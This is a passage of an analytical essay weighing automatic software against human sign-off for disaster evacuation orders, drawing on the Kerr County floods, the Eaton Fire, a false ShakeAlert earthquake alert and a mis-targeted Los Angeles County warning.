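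Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, studied the 2018 floods in 127 Japanese municipalities. Places with a higher false alarm ratio had more deaths, and their model gave a 99.7% probability of a positive link. This evidence is much weaker than it sounds, because they had ratios for only four prefectures, gave every municipality its prefecture's figure, and took that figure from the same flood that caused the deaths. Anything else that differed between the four prefectures could have produced the result.

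Two recent surveys of Japanese residents disagree about whether people who think false alarms are common are less likely to act on flood warnings. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people on Kyushu, in southern Japan. Those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a warning turned out to be false. As in the American surveys, the actual false alarm ratio had no significant link to what people believed. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports that even believing false alarms were common had no significant effect on protective action among 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo.

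Writers on both sides cite the same laboratory experiment from the University of Washington. PreventionWeb presents it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite it as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. Both descriptions can be right if the effect is small.

Surveys of this size can't rule out the small effect that tripled the town's threshold. If a survey compares two groups of about 200 people, chance can easily produce a gap of ten percentage points in the share who evacuate. With two groups of about 2,000, it can still produce a gap of three points. A survey that finds "no significant effect" could therefore still have missed a drop of 1%.

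People may also tire of accurate alerts. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* uses location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people responded to more than 3,000 alerts. People moved to shelter quickly, and the researchers estimate that this prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties. But the response weakened the longer people had lived under the emergency, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. If that also holds for floods and fires, software that sends many accurate orders could make people less responsive to them.

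Sending fewer orders can also damage trust. In an American survey that Lim and colleagues cite, missed tornadoes lowered trust in the weather service, just as false alarms did. Kotani and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment in which frequent evacuation advisories made more people leave at first, but the effect faded. People who were used to frequent advisories also treated the absence of one as a reason to stay. If a town relied on software to issue every order, residents might likewise take the absence of an order as a reason to stay.

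### Who should set the values

The examples so far have counted only deaths, but evacuations also cost money, and software can't weigh money against deaths unless someone puts a price on a life. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) shows how much this price matters for Auckland, a New Zealand city built on a volcanic field. If a life is valued at NZ$4.46 million, a three-month evacuation is justified once the chance of volcanic impact reaches 0.8%. If a life is valued at 25 times the country's annual output per person, or NZ$1.8 million, the threshold rises to 2.0%. So if volcanologists put the chance at 1%, software using the higher value would order an evacuation, while software using the lower value would not.

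Lost wages matter much less in a short evacuation. If 1,200 workers in the invented town each lost a day's pay of $150, the total would be $180,000. With a life valued at $10 million, that is equivalent to 0.018 deaths, and it raises the threshold only from 0.5% to 0.59%. For a three-month evacuation, economic costs can determine whether an order is justified. The Auckland thresholds in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* imply a cost of about NZ$37,000 per evacuee.

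Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. In the invented town, assuming that a false alarm puts off 1% of people rather than 0% changes the threshold by a factor of three, and no existing study shows which figure is right. A software company could set that figure in a settings file that the officials who bought the program might never see.

A total can also obscure who is harmed. Murakami and colleagues gave each day of anyone's life equal weight. In a delayed evacuation, radiation would have taken 27 days of life, 26 of them from the staff. Software that minimised the total would have kept the staff in the contaminated area to protect the residents. That may be the right choice, but it is a decision about what staff owe the residents in their care, and the staff would surely want a say in it.

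These are political judgements, so elected officials should make them in public before a disaster. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) proposes a similar approach for Vesuvius, in which scientists set numerical rules while the volcano is quiet so that others can examine them in advance. Eaves and colleagues want Māori tribes and community groups to help choose the thresholds that trigger action, and want agencies to explain their decisions publicly after each event.

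Once officials have fixed B, C and the method for estimating p, only arithmetic remains, so approving the threshold is most of the decision, much as it is when they approve the water level that triggers a siren. But the values can change during an emergency. If the chance of fire is 10% and moving the care home's residents would cause five expected deaths, they should stay. If ambulances and nurses then arrive and the expected deaths from moving drop to one, the residents should leave, even though the forecast hasn't changed. Software without data on the ambulances would not order them to leave.

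## The case for: human decisions often come too late

An official at the care home could see the ambulances arrive and change the order. But that official also has to be awake, reachable and willing to act, and in several recent disasters the people in charge were not. The argument for letting software give the order has four premises:

1. Many people die in disasters where the evacuation order came late or never came.
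2. Most of the delay lies in the human decision.
3. Software would have had the evidence to act in time.
4. Software would decide at least as well as an official.

All four have to be true. If most of the time was spent typing and sending messages, for instance, officials could save it with better tools and still make the decision themselves. If nobody measured the river upstream, a program would have had no more information than the sheriff did.

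### Late and missing orders

ProPublica found at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit communities sent no alert over IPAWS, the national alert system, or sent one only when people were already caught in the fire, flood or mudslide. In the autumn of 2016, officials around Gatlinburg, Tennessee, spent 15 minutes discussing an evacuation order while wildfires approached. Power and mobile service failed, many people in the fire's path could no longer receive the order, and more than a dozen died. A year later, officials in Sonoma County, California, sent no IPAWS alerts to phones, because they feared people outside the danger area would get them too and jam the roads. Two dozen people died. Art Botterell, a retired emergency coordinator for the state of California, told ProPublica that the most common fault in warning systems is "failure to initiate warnings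 in the first place".

ProPublica counted only the failures, so its count doesn't show how often officials are late. It also doesn't show how many of the dead an earlier order would have saved. After 2017, Sonoma County enlarged its emergency office from five employees to 20 and became one of the counties that sent the most alerts. In 2020 it had two more major wildfires, and nobody in the county died in them. Those fires moved less swiftly through densely populated areas than the worst of 2017's, so the alerts don't fully explain the lack of deaths. Still, the result suggests that timely orders, which Sonoma achieved by hiring more staff, save lives.

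In Altadena, all but one of the Eaton Fire's 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue, where the evacuation order came at 3:25 a.m., according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*. The order came before the main fire front arrived, but after embers had started fires in the area. Los Angeles County's extract from the McChrystal review mentions older residents who did not follow alerts and may have had trouble moving. It also says that a phrase spread on social media, "The fire is moving east", made some people in Altadena reluctant to leave. An earlier order would probably have saved some of the 18 people who died west of Lake Avenue, but it is unlikely to have saved them all.

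### Kerr County, 4 July 2025

The Guadalupe River flood of July 2025 killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas, 37 of them children, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The weather service had announced the afternoon before that flooding was possible. At 1:14 a.m. its forecasters sent a flash flood warning to phones in part of the county, including Hunt, where the river's two forks meet. The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3:00 and crested at more than 37 feet at 5:10.

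The three county officials responsible for raising the alarm were asleep, according to their testimony at a legislative hearing (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Rob Kelly, the county judge and head of emergency management, was at a lake house outside Austin. William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, was at home ill. Larry Leitha, the sheriff, had gone to bed without worrying about the weather, and a deputy contacted him at 4:20 a.m. By then callers had been reporting high water to the sheriff's two dispatchers for almost an hour and a half. At 4:22 a volunteer fire chief asked for an alert over CodeRED, the opt-in service. A sergeant approved it a minute later, but it did not go out for another 40 minutes, shortly before the crest at Hunt.

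The county's alert went out about 229 minutes after the first flash flood warning. Nobody requested an alert for the first 188 minutes. Approving the request then took one minute, and sending the alert took 40. On these figures, a law abolishing human sign-off would have saved one minute. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) gives a different account, in which dispatchers sent alerts late because they were waiting for a supervisor's approval. If that account is right, sign-off also caused some of the 40-minute delay.

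A supporter of automation can answer that the 188 minutes are the real delay, since nobody can approve an alert while asleep. The weather service's call logs support this. Forecasters rang the coordinator without success at 3:39 and 4:42, and got through at 6:19. They rang the sheriff's office three times without success between 3:40 and 3:43, and got through at 4:32. A program that prepared an evacuation order at 1:14 and telephoned the same people for approval would probably have got no answer either. Tom Fahy, an official of a weather service union, said of the warnings that "there was nobody listening at 4 o’clock in the morning", in the Washington Examiner's *Kerr County lacked ‘last mile’ warning to get NWS alerts to residents*.

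The emergency coordinator in neighbouring Kendall County was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling", stayed in touch with the sheriff's office through the night and opened the emergency operations centre at 4:00. Kendall is downstream and had more time, but its coordinator was watching before the river had risen in either county. Satija and Grunau report that Kerr County had not appointed anyone to stand in for Thomas when he was ill. A deputy on night duty could have saved most of the 188 minutes without any new powers for software.

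Waking Thomas earlier might not have been enough. When he woke, he sent no IPAWS alert because the weather service had already sent more than a dozen and he thought that was enough. He could have sent one, since Good Morning America reported that the county had added IPAWS to CodeRED in 2021 to reach tourists and others who had not registered. His decision was poor rather than slow, and a duty roster would not have prevented it, so it is better evidence for automation than the sleeping officials are.

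### Why officials hesitate

Investigators have completed reviews of 11 of the 15 disasters ProPublica examined, and in nine they identified a lack of training or planning as a key problem. In the San Jose area, which flooded in early 2017, reviewers found that officials generally did not know how to use the alert technology. Software that sent orders on its own would avoid this problem, but so would software that wrote the order and had an official press a button to send it. Neither would help a county that can't afford alert software, and in a study by Argonne National Laboratory that ProPublica cites, 82% of local emergency managers named lack of funding as their main barrier to adopting more technology.

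Training does less to address officials' fear of ordering an unnecessary evacuation. Emergency managers have lost their jobs after warning of a disaster that then fizzled out. Officials in Kerr County said after the 2025 flood that they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering evacuations, according to Keller and Boone. A pre-authorised trigger helps because officials choose the threshold in calm conditions and can't raise it during an emergency for fear of another round of angry phone calls. They might set it too high initially, but residents would have a chance to object before the flood.

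### What software would have known in Texas

Even software with full authority in Kerr County would have needed a signal to act on. The table lists the signals that could have triggered an automatic evacuation order on 4 July 2025 and how long before flood stage each was available.

| Signal | Time | Before flood stage at Hunt (about 3:00) | Before flood stage at Kerrville (about 6:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
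| Flash flood warning for the Hunt area | 1:14 a.m. | 106 minutes | 286 minutes |
| Reading above flood stage from the Hunt gauge | By about 3:22 a.m. | Too late | At least 158 minutes |
| River flood warning for Kerrville | 3:33 a.m. | Too late | 147 minutes |
| Flash flood emergency near Hunt | 4:03 a.m. | Too late | 117 minutes |

The times come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The time given for the gauge allows for readings that arrive every 15 minutes, with a further delay of up to seven minutes.

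There is a strong case for automation in Kerrville, a city about nine and a half miles downstream of Hunt. Its first phone alert came at 5:34, only 26 minutes before flood stage. Forecasters had predicted the flooding two hours earlier, at 3:33, in a river flood warning, but the weather service's system doesn't send those to phones. A rule that sent the warning to phones would have given Kerrville those two hours. The delay at this step came from a system configured badly long before the flood, not from a slow official, and an automatic order would depend on the same kind of configuration.

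At Hunt, only the 1:14 warning came early enough, but a system that ordered an evacuation after every such warning would also have done so on many nights when little happened. The weather service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year nationwide, and its local office classifies all of its own as serious enough to send to phones. Thomas told the legislators that the forecasts that night "were not materially different from past events that did not result in flooding". A program using the same forecasts would have had the same difficulty telling this flood from those events. An automatic order might still have been right for the camps, where a false alarm does far less harm than evacuating Kerrville would.

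The river gauges would not have helped the camps. Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counsellors died, is on the river's South Fork, about five miles upstream of Hunt, and in 2025 that fork had no river gauge above Hunt. The water therefore passed the camp before it reached a gauge. Forecasters also had no upstream river readings and could not reach anyone at the county, so they declared the 4:03 emergency based on radar and rain gauges.

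### What software would have known in Altadena

The commanders in Altadena were awake, so the dispute is over whether they could have decided before 2:18 a.m. McChrystal's original review seemed to show that they could have, because firefighters in the field had suggested evacuating the area from Altadena to La Cañada Flintridge hours before the alert, according to PBS SoCal's *After action report finds outdated, unclear and contradictory alerts*.

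The May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) weakens that evidence but doesn't eliminate it. The phone call came at 11:23 p.m., and the texts that followed named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. But the field staff still remember making the wider suggestion, which the commanders still don't remember hearing. The amendment states only that the texts "do not confirm" the suggestion, and McChrystal Group left all its findings and recommendations unchanged.

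Citygate's report, published the same month, went further and found no delay. According to the fire department's summary, *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the existing orders "remained effective until 2:18 a.m.", and commanders acted immediately after that. Citygate blamed the wind, which had grounded the aircraft and left commanders "blind" to the fire's movements.

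Not everyone accepted this. In *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026), Botterell called complaints about inadequate intelligence "traditional deflections" that don't improve future outcomes. Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that the report felt like another "slap in the face". Judy Chu, the member of Congress who had called for an investigation, said the earlier review "raises more questions than it answers", according to the South Pasadenan.

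The argument about software depends more on what anyone could have known than on who was to blame. Callers began reporting fire west of Lake Avenue at 10:50 p.m. Damage inspectors later found no damage at any of the places the callers named, and Citygate thinks downed power lines probably explain the reports from before 1 a.m. The first building fire that inspectors could confirm west of the avenue had started by 12:55. By 2:00, radio reports described embers landing deeper in Altadena.

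When a program would have ordered the evacuation depends on which of these signals it used. If it had acted on the first emergency call, the order would have gone out more than four and a half hours sooner. That order would have proved right, but it would have been based on reports of fires that left no trace. If the program had waited for the first burning building, the order would have gone out two and a half hours sooner. But inspectors confirmed that building only afterwards, and at 12:55 the program would have received just one more call like the earlier ones. A program that tracked the main fire front by satellite would have ordered the evacuation later than the commanders did, because the images appear to show the front crossing Lake Avenue only after 5 a.m.

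So the grounding of aircraft would have hampered a program too, though it would still have had some data. The department has since adopted FireGuard, the National Guard programme that produced those satellite images. It is also testing another satellite service that tracks embers, and is buying a new dispatch system. These tools would help a commander as much as a program.

A lower threshold for ordering evacuations might have helped more than better information. Between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m. the commanders requested no new orders, because every area they believed was affected or at risk already had an order or warning. Winds reached 90 miles an hour near the fire and 65 in Altadena, and often changed direction. If there was even a 5% chance at 11 p.m. that the fire would turn west by morning, the cost-loss rule would very likely have favoured moving people. A program with a low threshold could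 have applied that rule, and so could the commanders if the county had required them to warn every zone next to an evacuated one.

### Whether software decides as well as people

Given the same evidence, a program might decide at least as accurately as an official. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) compared an AI agent with 61 people who had experience of disasters. They reported that the agent was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, a difference of about 25 percentage points, or 38.93% in relative terms.

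Each scenario in the test had five steps. The agent or person first judged whether a tweet and its picture said anything useful about a disaster, and then what kind of help the tweet concerned. In the other three steps, they judged how bad the damage looked in a picture from the ground, a satellite image and a drone image. At any step they could ask for another item, for a small deduction in points. The agent made its choices using only the scores that image and text classifiers gave the possible answers. The people saw the items without the scores, after a short tutorial. Guessing would have been right about 45% of the time.

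The software had an advantage that had little to do with disasters. Its developers had trained it on thousands of labelled examples from the same collections, so it had learned where those labellers drew the line between "little" and "severe" damage, while the people had to guess. Only 12 of the 61 people were what the paper calls stakeholders, people involved in running rescue or relief work, and they scored 65.2%, slightly below the disaster victims' 65.8%. If professional experience made no difference, the test probably didn't measure what professionals are good at.

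Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports an average score of 1.4 for the agent, but it also reports that the agent got the top score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would put the average above 4.5.

The study does support the claim that software can sort large numbers of reports faster and more consistently than people can. That would have been useful in Kerr County, where two dispatchers were handling everything, and in Altadena, where fire reports were accumulating in the dispatch records. Dcruz and colleagues suggest that people also perform worse as they tire. The stakeholder who completed the most scenarios scored only 59%, although the busiest volunteer scored slightly above the volunteer average.

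But the test only measured how well the classifiers labelled pictures. Nobody had to decide on an evacuation, and there was no forecast, deadline or road to clear. The scoring also counted a missed destroyed building the same as a false report of one, which matters because the classifier for drone images found only 47% of the destroyed buildings. The classifiers were small and of an older design, so a current AI model would probably score well above 88% on the same labelling task.

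A disaster simulation in *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to real decisions. AI agents acting without people had the most casualties of any group, 240.1, and misallocated 42.5% of their resources. A team of AI agents and human experts had 31.5 casualties and took only slightly longer. The developers were testing their own system in their own simulation, so the size of the gap means little. But the result counts against the assumption that involving a human must make the process much slower.

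### The sirens of July 2026

Kerr County decided against flood sirens in 2017 because of the cost and public objections, according to KPRC's *Dozens of Texas counties working on plans to install flood warning sirens* (2026). After the 2025 flood, the Upper Guadalupe River Authority installed six near the youth camps in the west of the county, and local officials disagreed about who or what should set them off.

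Shorey Harmon, who had replaced Thomas as coordinator, told a public meeting in June 2026 that he would decide whether to sound the sirens, using weather service reports and gauge readings. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Ingram, wanted the system automated. If somebody has to push the button, he told Satija and Grunau, "I don’t think it’s any good". The events of the previous summer supported his view. One reason to leave the decision with Harmon was that the county had only nine gauges for the whole river, with just one on each fork. An automatic siren depends on a nearby gauge, and the two forks, which together are more than 40 miles long, had none along most of their length.

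The river rose again on 16 July, two weeks after that article appeared and before the county had announced a finished protocol. Three of the six sirens sounded, two on the South Fork and one in Hunt. In *How new flood sirens and warning upgrades helped Kerr County* (Salinas, 2026), the river authority's manager says the other three did not sound because their sites had only minor flooding.

The evidence suggests that people set off the sirens after looking at the gauges. In a June statement, Kerr County said that its procedures would define "who has the authority to trigger a siren". Harmon triggered the sirens himself in that month's test, according to The Kerr County Lead's *UGRA’s RiverHub dashboard goes live as first six flood sirens pass testing* (2026). UGRA says that river data pass to the siren system automatically, but that the purpose is to help emergency managers make the right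 decision. After the flood, county commissioner Tom Jones told reporters that the county had activated the sirens under its protocols, according to KPRC's *‘We were ready to go’* (2026). The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026) adds that it did so "based on rising water levels".

None of these accounts identifies who pressed the button, so the trigger may have been automatic. Clayton (2026) reports in *Kerr County officials* that Jones praised the system's "fail-safes" and that the sheriff mentioned a backup failsafe. Neither explained whether this meant a trigger that works without people or just a spare radio link. The private River Sentry towers did respond to the water alone.

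Reports also differ widely on how many alerts the county sent. Jones gave a total of 59, starting at 1:36 a.m. An Associated Press review found four from the county and one from the city of Kerrville (Keller and Boone). The reporters counted only wireless emergency alerts, while Jones's total consisted mostly or entirely of messages to people registered with CodeRED. KPRC describes all 59 as CodeRED notifications, while The Kerr County Lead says they included IPAWS alerts. The smaller count matters more for a tourist in a riverside cabin, who is unlikely to be registered with CodeRED. The county had sent no wireless emergency alerts a year earlier.

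One person died in Kerr County in the 2026 flood, compared with 117 the year before. The two floods were too different to attribute the drop in deaths to the sirens or to the officials who sounded them. In 2025, 7 to 12 inches of rain fell on a small area in about three hours, at night and on a holiday weekend. In 2026, the rain came in rounds over several days, often in daylight, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The heaviest rain in Kerr County fell around Kerrville, downstream of the camps, and the river near Hunt peaked much lower than in 2025. Residents also remembered the previous year's flood and took the alerts more seriously.

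Officials also had time to prepare. Forecasters began briefing them on Sunday, and the county set up a command post on Tuesday evening, before the worst of the flooding on Thursday. The National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Emergency for Hunt and Kerrville* (2026), issued at 3:00 a.m., cited reports from emergency managers, whom forecasters had been unable to reach a year earlier. Kerrville's mayor said the new dashboard of river and rainfall readings had saved lives because crews used it to plan evacuations and close bridges.

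Kelly was asleep when the water began to rise in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2026 a command post was already running, so someone woke him at about 1:30 a.m. with the rainfall figures. But a storm like the one in 2025, which gave little sign of how bad it would be, could easily come on a night with no command post. Harmon can sound the sirens from his phone, but he may be asleep too, and he is the only employee listed on the website of the county's emergency office.

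## The case against: software errors reach everyone at once

A siren that nobody has to press would not depend on whether Harmon was awake, but it would also sound whenever its software was wrong. Opponents of automatic orders argue in three steps:

1. Software fails in ways its makers did not foresee.
2. One failure can reach millions of people within seconds.
3. Taking an order back is slower than sending it.

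Opponents of automated orders conclude that a person should check every order before it goes out. This also assumes that the person will catch the error, and will do so in time for people to evacuate. Recent false alerts support the three steps of their argument fairly well, but support this assumption much less.

### An earthquake that never happened

On the morning of 4 December 2025, phones across northern California showed a message to drop, cover and hold on. ShakeAlert, the USGS warning system, had reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

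A passing truck can shake one sensor, so ShakeAlert requires data from at least four, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, as its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). That morning the software received readings from five stations and treated them as one earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned, according to USGS. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

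Requiring several sensors to agree works well only if they fail independently. Suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a false reading in any minute. The chance that four particular stations all do so in the same minute is one in a trillion. But if three of them depend on one communications link that has the same chance of failing, a rule that requires four sensors can be met by the link failure and one more false reading, and the chance of a false alert rises to about one in a million.

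The engineers had prepared for bad readings, but not for several faults at once. USGS says the software had safeguards against signals of this kind. Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run the system, said the software should have discarded the data, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025).

Nobody could have stopped the alert, because ShakeAlert is fully automated and the staff on watch checked the data only afterward. USGS's log shows that the first message went out at 8:07:09 a.m. Staff had deleted the earthquake from the website by 8:20, within about 13 minutes, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). USGS announced the cancellation on X at 8:45, about 38 minutes after the first message, according to SFist (2025). Officials at first believed that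 the ground had really moved at four or more stations, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. USGS published its preliminary explanation 40 days later.

A check beforehand would have prevented this false alert. But if the earthquake had been real, its shaking would have reached Carson City about 7 seconds after the message and Reno after about 12.

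The MyShake app's team counted more than 170 real alerts between 2019 and the false one. One false alert in 171 is about 0.6%, but with only one case, the long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The Congressional Research Service counted 41 public alerts up to September 2023, so it and the MyShake team are probably counting different things. Either way, Californians received one alert for an earthquake that didn't happen in just over six years. Since then, the system has also alerted well over a million people to a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County in June 2026, according to ABC7.

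The first estimate for the Mendocino earthquake was too high, so phones in Reno received the alert too. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, that she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered. That preference is sensible when a false alarm means spending a minute under a table. The geologist Dengler (2025), in *It's December*, considers the December alert useful practice and adds that anyone who feels no shaking within a minute can safely assume none is coming.

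A false evacuation order can mislead people for longer than a false earthquake alert, which they can dismiss after a minute without shaking. People fleeing a wave or a toxic cloud can't tell so quickly that the order was a mistake, and they may keep driving until somebody tells them to stop. An error rate acceptable for earthquake alerts could therefore be far too high for evacuation orders.

After the false alert, the system's operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, according to Graff, and USGS began changing how the software recognises false triggers. Dengler (2026) reports in *Two interesting earthquake sequences* that Congress has since provided $34.85 million to upgrade Nevada's network and join it fully to California's, though the work will probably last until 2028.

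Until then, sparse data will also delay alerts. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck western Nevada in April 2026, ShakeAlert located it to within two miles, but the first alert took 17 seconds, nearly three times as long as at Indio. If the shaking spread as fast as it did at Indio, it had travelled about 60 kilometres by then.

### The lost polygon

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires began, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire, which had started that day. The county meant it for a small area near the fire, but it went to nearly 10 million people.

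Staff had chosen the right zones in the county's alerting software, made by Genasys. The software should have sent the outline of those zones to IPAWS with the text, but the outline never arrived, so the alert went to the whole county. Staff discovered the error at the same time as the public. The software gave no warning that the outline was missing, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report*, 2025). In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that it knew of no "obvious issues or anomalies" on the screen as staff drafted and sent the message.

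A person had therefore approved this alert, but the approval did not prevent the error. Staff approved a text and a set of zones, and the software sent that text to a different area. An approver can catch such an error only if the screen shows the exact message and target area the system will use.

Genasys denies that its software failed and blames an intermittent network fault during the fires. The network may well have lost the outline, but the program then sent an evacuation warning without one, which is a fault in the program. The company's remedy supports this view, because within 48 hours it had added checks that the target area is correct in every channel before an alert goes out. The software now also warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county. Nobody could reproduce the original error, so these checks may stop it from reaching the public again without removing its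 cause.

Information can also get lost after a message is sent. In May 2018 the National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine test, correctly coded as a test. Some system along the way shortened it and dropped the code, and television and radio stations warned Alaskans of a tsunami, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The message lasted nearly two minutes and mentioned only at the end that it was a test.

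Los Angeles County's staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. But a cancellation only keeps the alert from reaching more phones. People who had already received the evacuation warning had no message on their phones contradicting it until the correction arrived.

Vague wording made matters worse, because many readers couldn't tell whether the warning applied to them. If the text had named the neighbourhoods, people elsewhere could have ignored it even without the polygon. Some phones also repeated old alerts over the following days. The county suspected cell towers that had regained power, while Garcia's office blamed overloaded networks, missing message identifiers and alerts set to run for too long.

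The number of people reached matters because evacuating people is dangerous. If all 10 million had evacuated, and the death rate had matched that of the Hurricane Rita evacuation, 400 people would have died because of the false warning. Nothing like that happened, but the harm would have been more than 3,000 times what the same mistake would have caused in the invented riverside town.

Genasys says that the software also cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert during these fires, from 40–60 minutes to 6. That is hard to reconcile with McChrystal's estimate of 20 to 30 minutes, or with the 67 minutes in Altadena, so the company may have timed a shorter part of the process. McChrystal's 130-page review could have examined both the speed and the false alert, but it doesn't mention the false alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major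 glitch during emergency*. A county official suggested that this was because the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

### False alarms sent by people

Supporters of automation can reply that people send false alarms too. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 went out because an employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and clicked through the software's confirmation prompt. The agency stopped further transmission within minutes, but it had not prepared a correction and took 38 minutes to send one.

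In 2020 a duty officer in Ontario mistakenly sent millions of people an alert about an incident at a nuclear power plant. The province took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

| False alert | Source of the error | Time until a public correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2018 | An employee mistook a drill for an attack | 38 minutes |
| Ontario, 2020 | A duty officer's mistake | 108 minutes |
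| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | Software lost the target area | About 20 minutes |
| Northern California, December 2025 | Software combined five false readings | About 38 minutes |

These four cases show that a person's mistake can reach just as many people as a program's. One employee could alert all of Hawaii because the state's system could reach every phone from a single control. Four cases are too few to show that people correct software errors faster than their own.

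Washington State repeated the mistake on 29 November 2026. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off the Aleutian Islands at about 7 p.m., and the National Weather Service issued a tsunami warning for the area nearby. Staff at Washington's emergency agency set off the sirens along their own coast "before fully understanding the warning", according to a spokesperson quoted in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). In the coastal town of Ilwaco, cars filled a hill, and a city councillor heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. The state had no set procedure for telling residents that the sirens were a mistake, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026).

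The staff had time to read the warning properly. The first waves from a huge earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is closer to Washington than most of the Aleutians are, would take more than three hours to reach the state's coastal towns. A five-minute check would have used less than 3% of that time, so requiring a person to check every order is much easier to defend for distant tsunamis than for earthquakes.

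Software would probably have done better than the staff did in Washington. The weather service's warning named the places at risk, and a simple program could have determined that Washington was not among them. But such a program works only if it receives the target area intact, and the software in Los Angeles lost the target area. If the area were missing, a program for tsunami sirens would have to stop and call somebody rather than warn everyone.

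Human mistakes are easier to contain in some ways. A confused duty officer works in only one county, and a colleague may object before the message goes out. After the false missile alert, Hawaii's agency required two people to send an alert. A program will repeat its mistake wherever it is installed, whenever the same conditions recur.

Software errors can be easier to fix permanently, though, because engineers who find a fault can correct every copy of the program. Staff have to learn separately in each agency, and Hawaii's experience did not prevent the mistakes in Ontario two years later or in Washington almost nine years later.

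Software can also revise an estimate much faster than a person can, but this helps only if people hear about the revision in time. On 24 August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to move. Its network lowered the estimate to 6.4 after one second and to 3.7 after two, according to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026). China's national network measured 4.7, so the first estimate implied about 30,000 times too much energy. The corrections came too late for many users, who had already panicked.

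### Deliberate interference

People can also set off a warning system on purpose. One night in April 2017, an intruder triggered all 156 of Dallas's outdoor sirens, and the city needed about an hour and a half to silence them. A rule requiring official approval protects a city from intruders only if the sirens reject unapproved commands.

Automatic orders give attackers another target, the sensors. If a river reading can trigger an evacuation order by itself, somebody who falsifies the reading can trigger one without breaking into the alerting system. An official who phones a firefighter at the river before approving the order could discover that the water is low. This is a good argument for a human check where there is time for one, provided the official consults something other than the falsified data.

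An attack can also prevent alerts from going out. On 10 November 2025, hackers broke into the older version of CodeRED, the opt-in service, according to the January minutes of Washington's state emergency communications committee (Washington SECC, 2026). The company behind CodeRED shut that version down, and communities across the United States had to find other ways to reach their residents. Human sign-off would not have helped them, because officials can't send an order over a service that no longer works.

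A backup service helps only if it is working when the main one fails. After the false alert of January 2025, Los Angeles County stopped using Genasys for about three weeks and had the state send its alerts over CodeRED. If the Genasys fault had appeared during the CodeRED outage ten months later, the county might have had to find a third system during a fire.

### Many towns, one vendor

Genasys says that agencies in 39 states use its products and that its alerting platform is the most widely used of its kind in California. The Kenneth Fire error affected one message in one county, but a fault in a shared server or a software update could affect every customer on the same day.

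Suppose 100 towns each issue their own evacuation orders, and officials in each town issue a false one once a century on average. Together, the towns would have about one false order a year, and very rarely more than five. Now suppose all 100 towns use the same automatic software, which fails once a century on average and orders every town to evacuate. The average is still one false order a year, but the orders come 100 at a time.

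A hundred mistaken evacuations would probably do more harm if they happened all at once than if they happened at different times. When one town empties by mistake, its neighbours can lend it police and shelter beds and report that there is no fire. If the neighbours are evacuating too, they can't help, and their cars are on the same roads. A failure that stops orders from going out is also worse when it affects every agency at once, because no nearby agency can send the warning for another.

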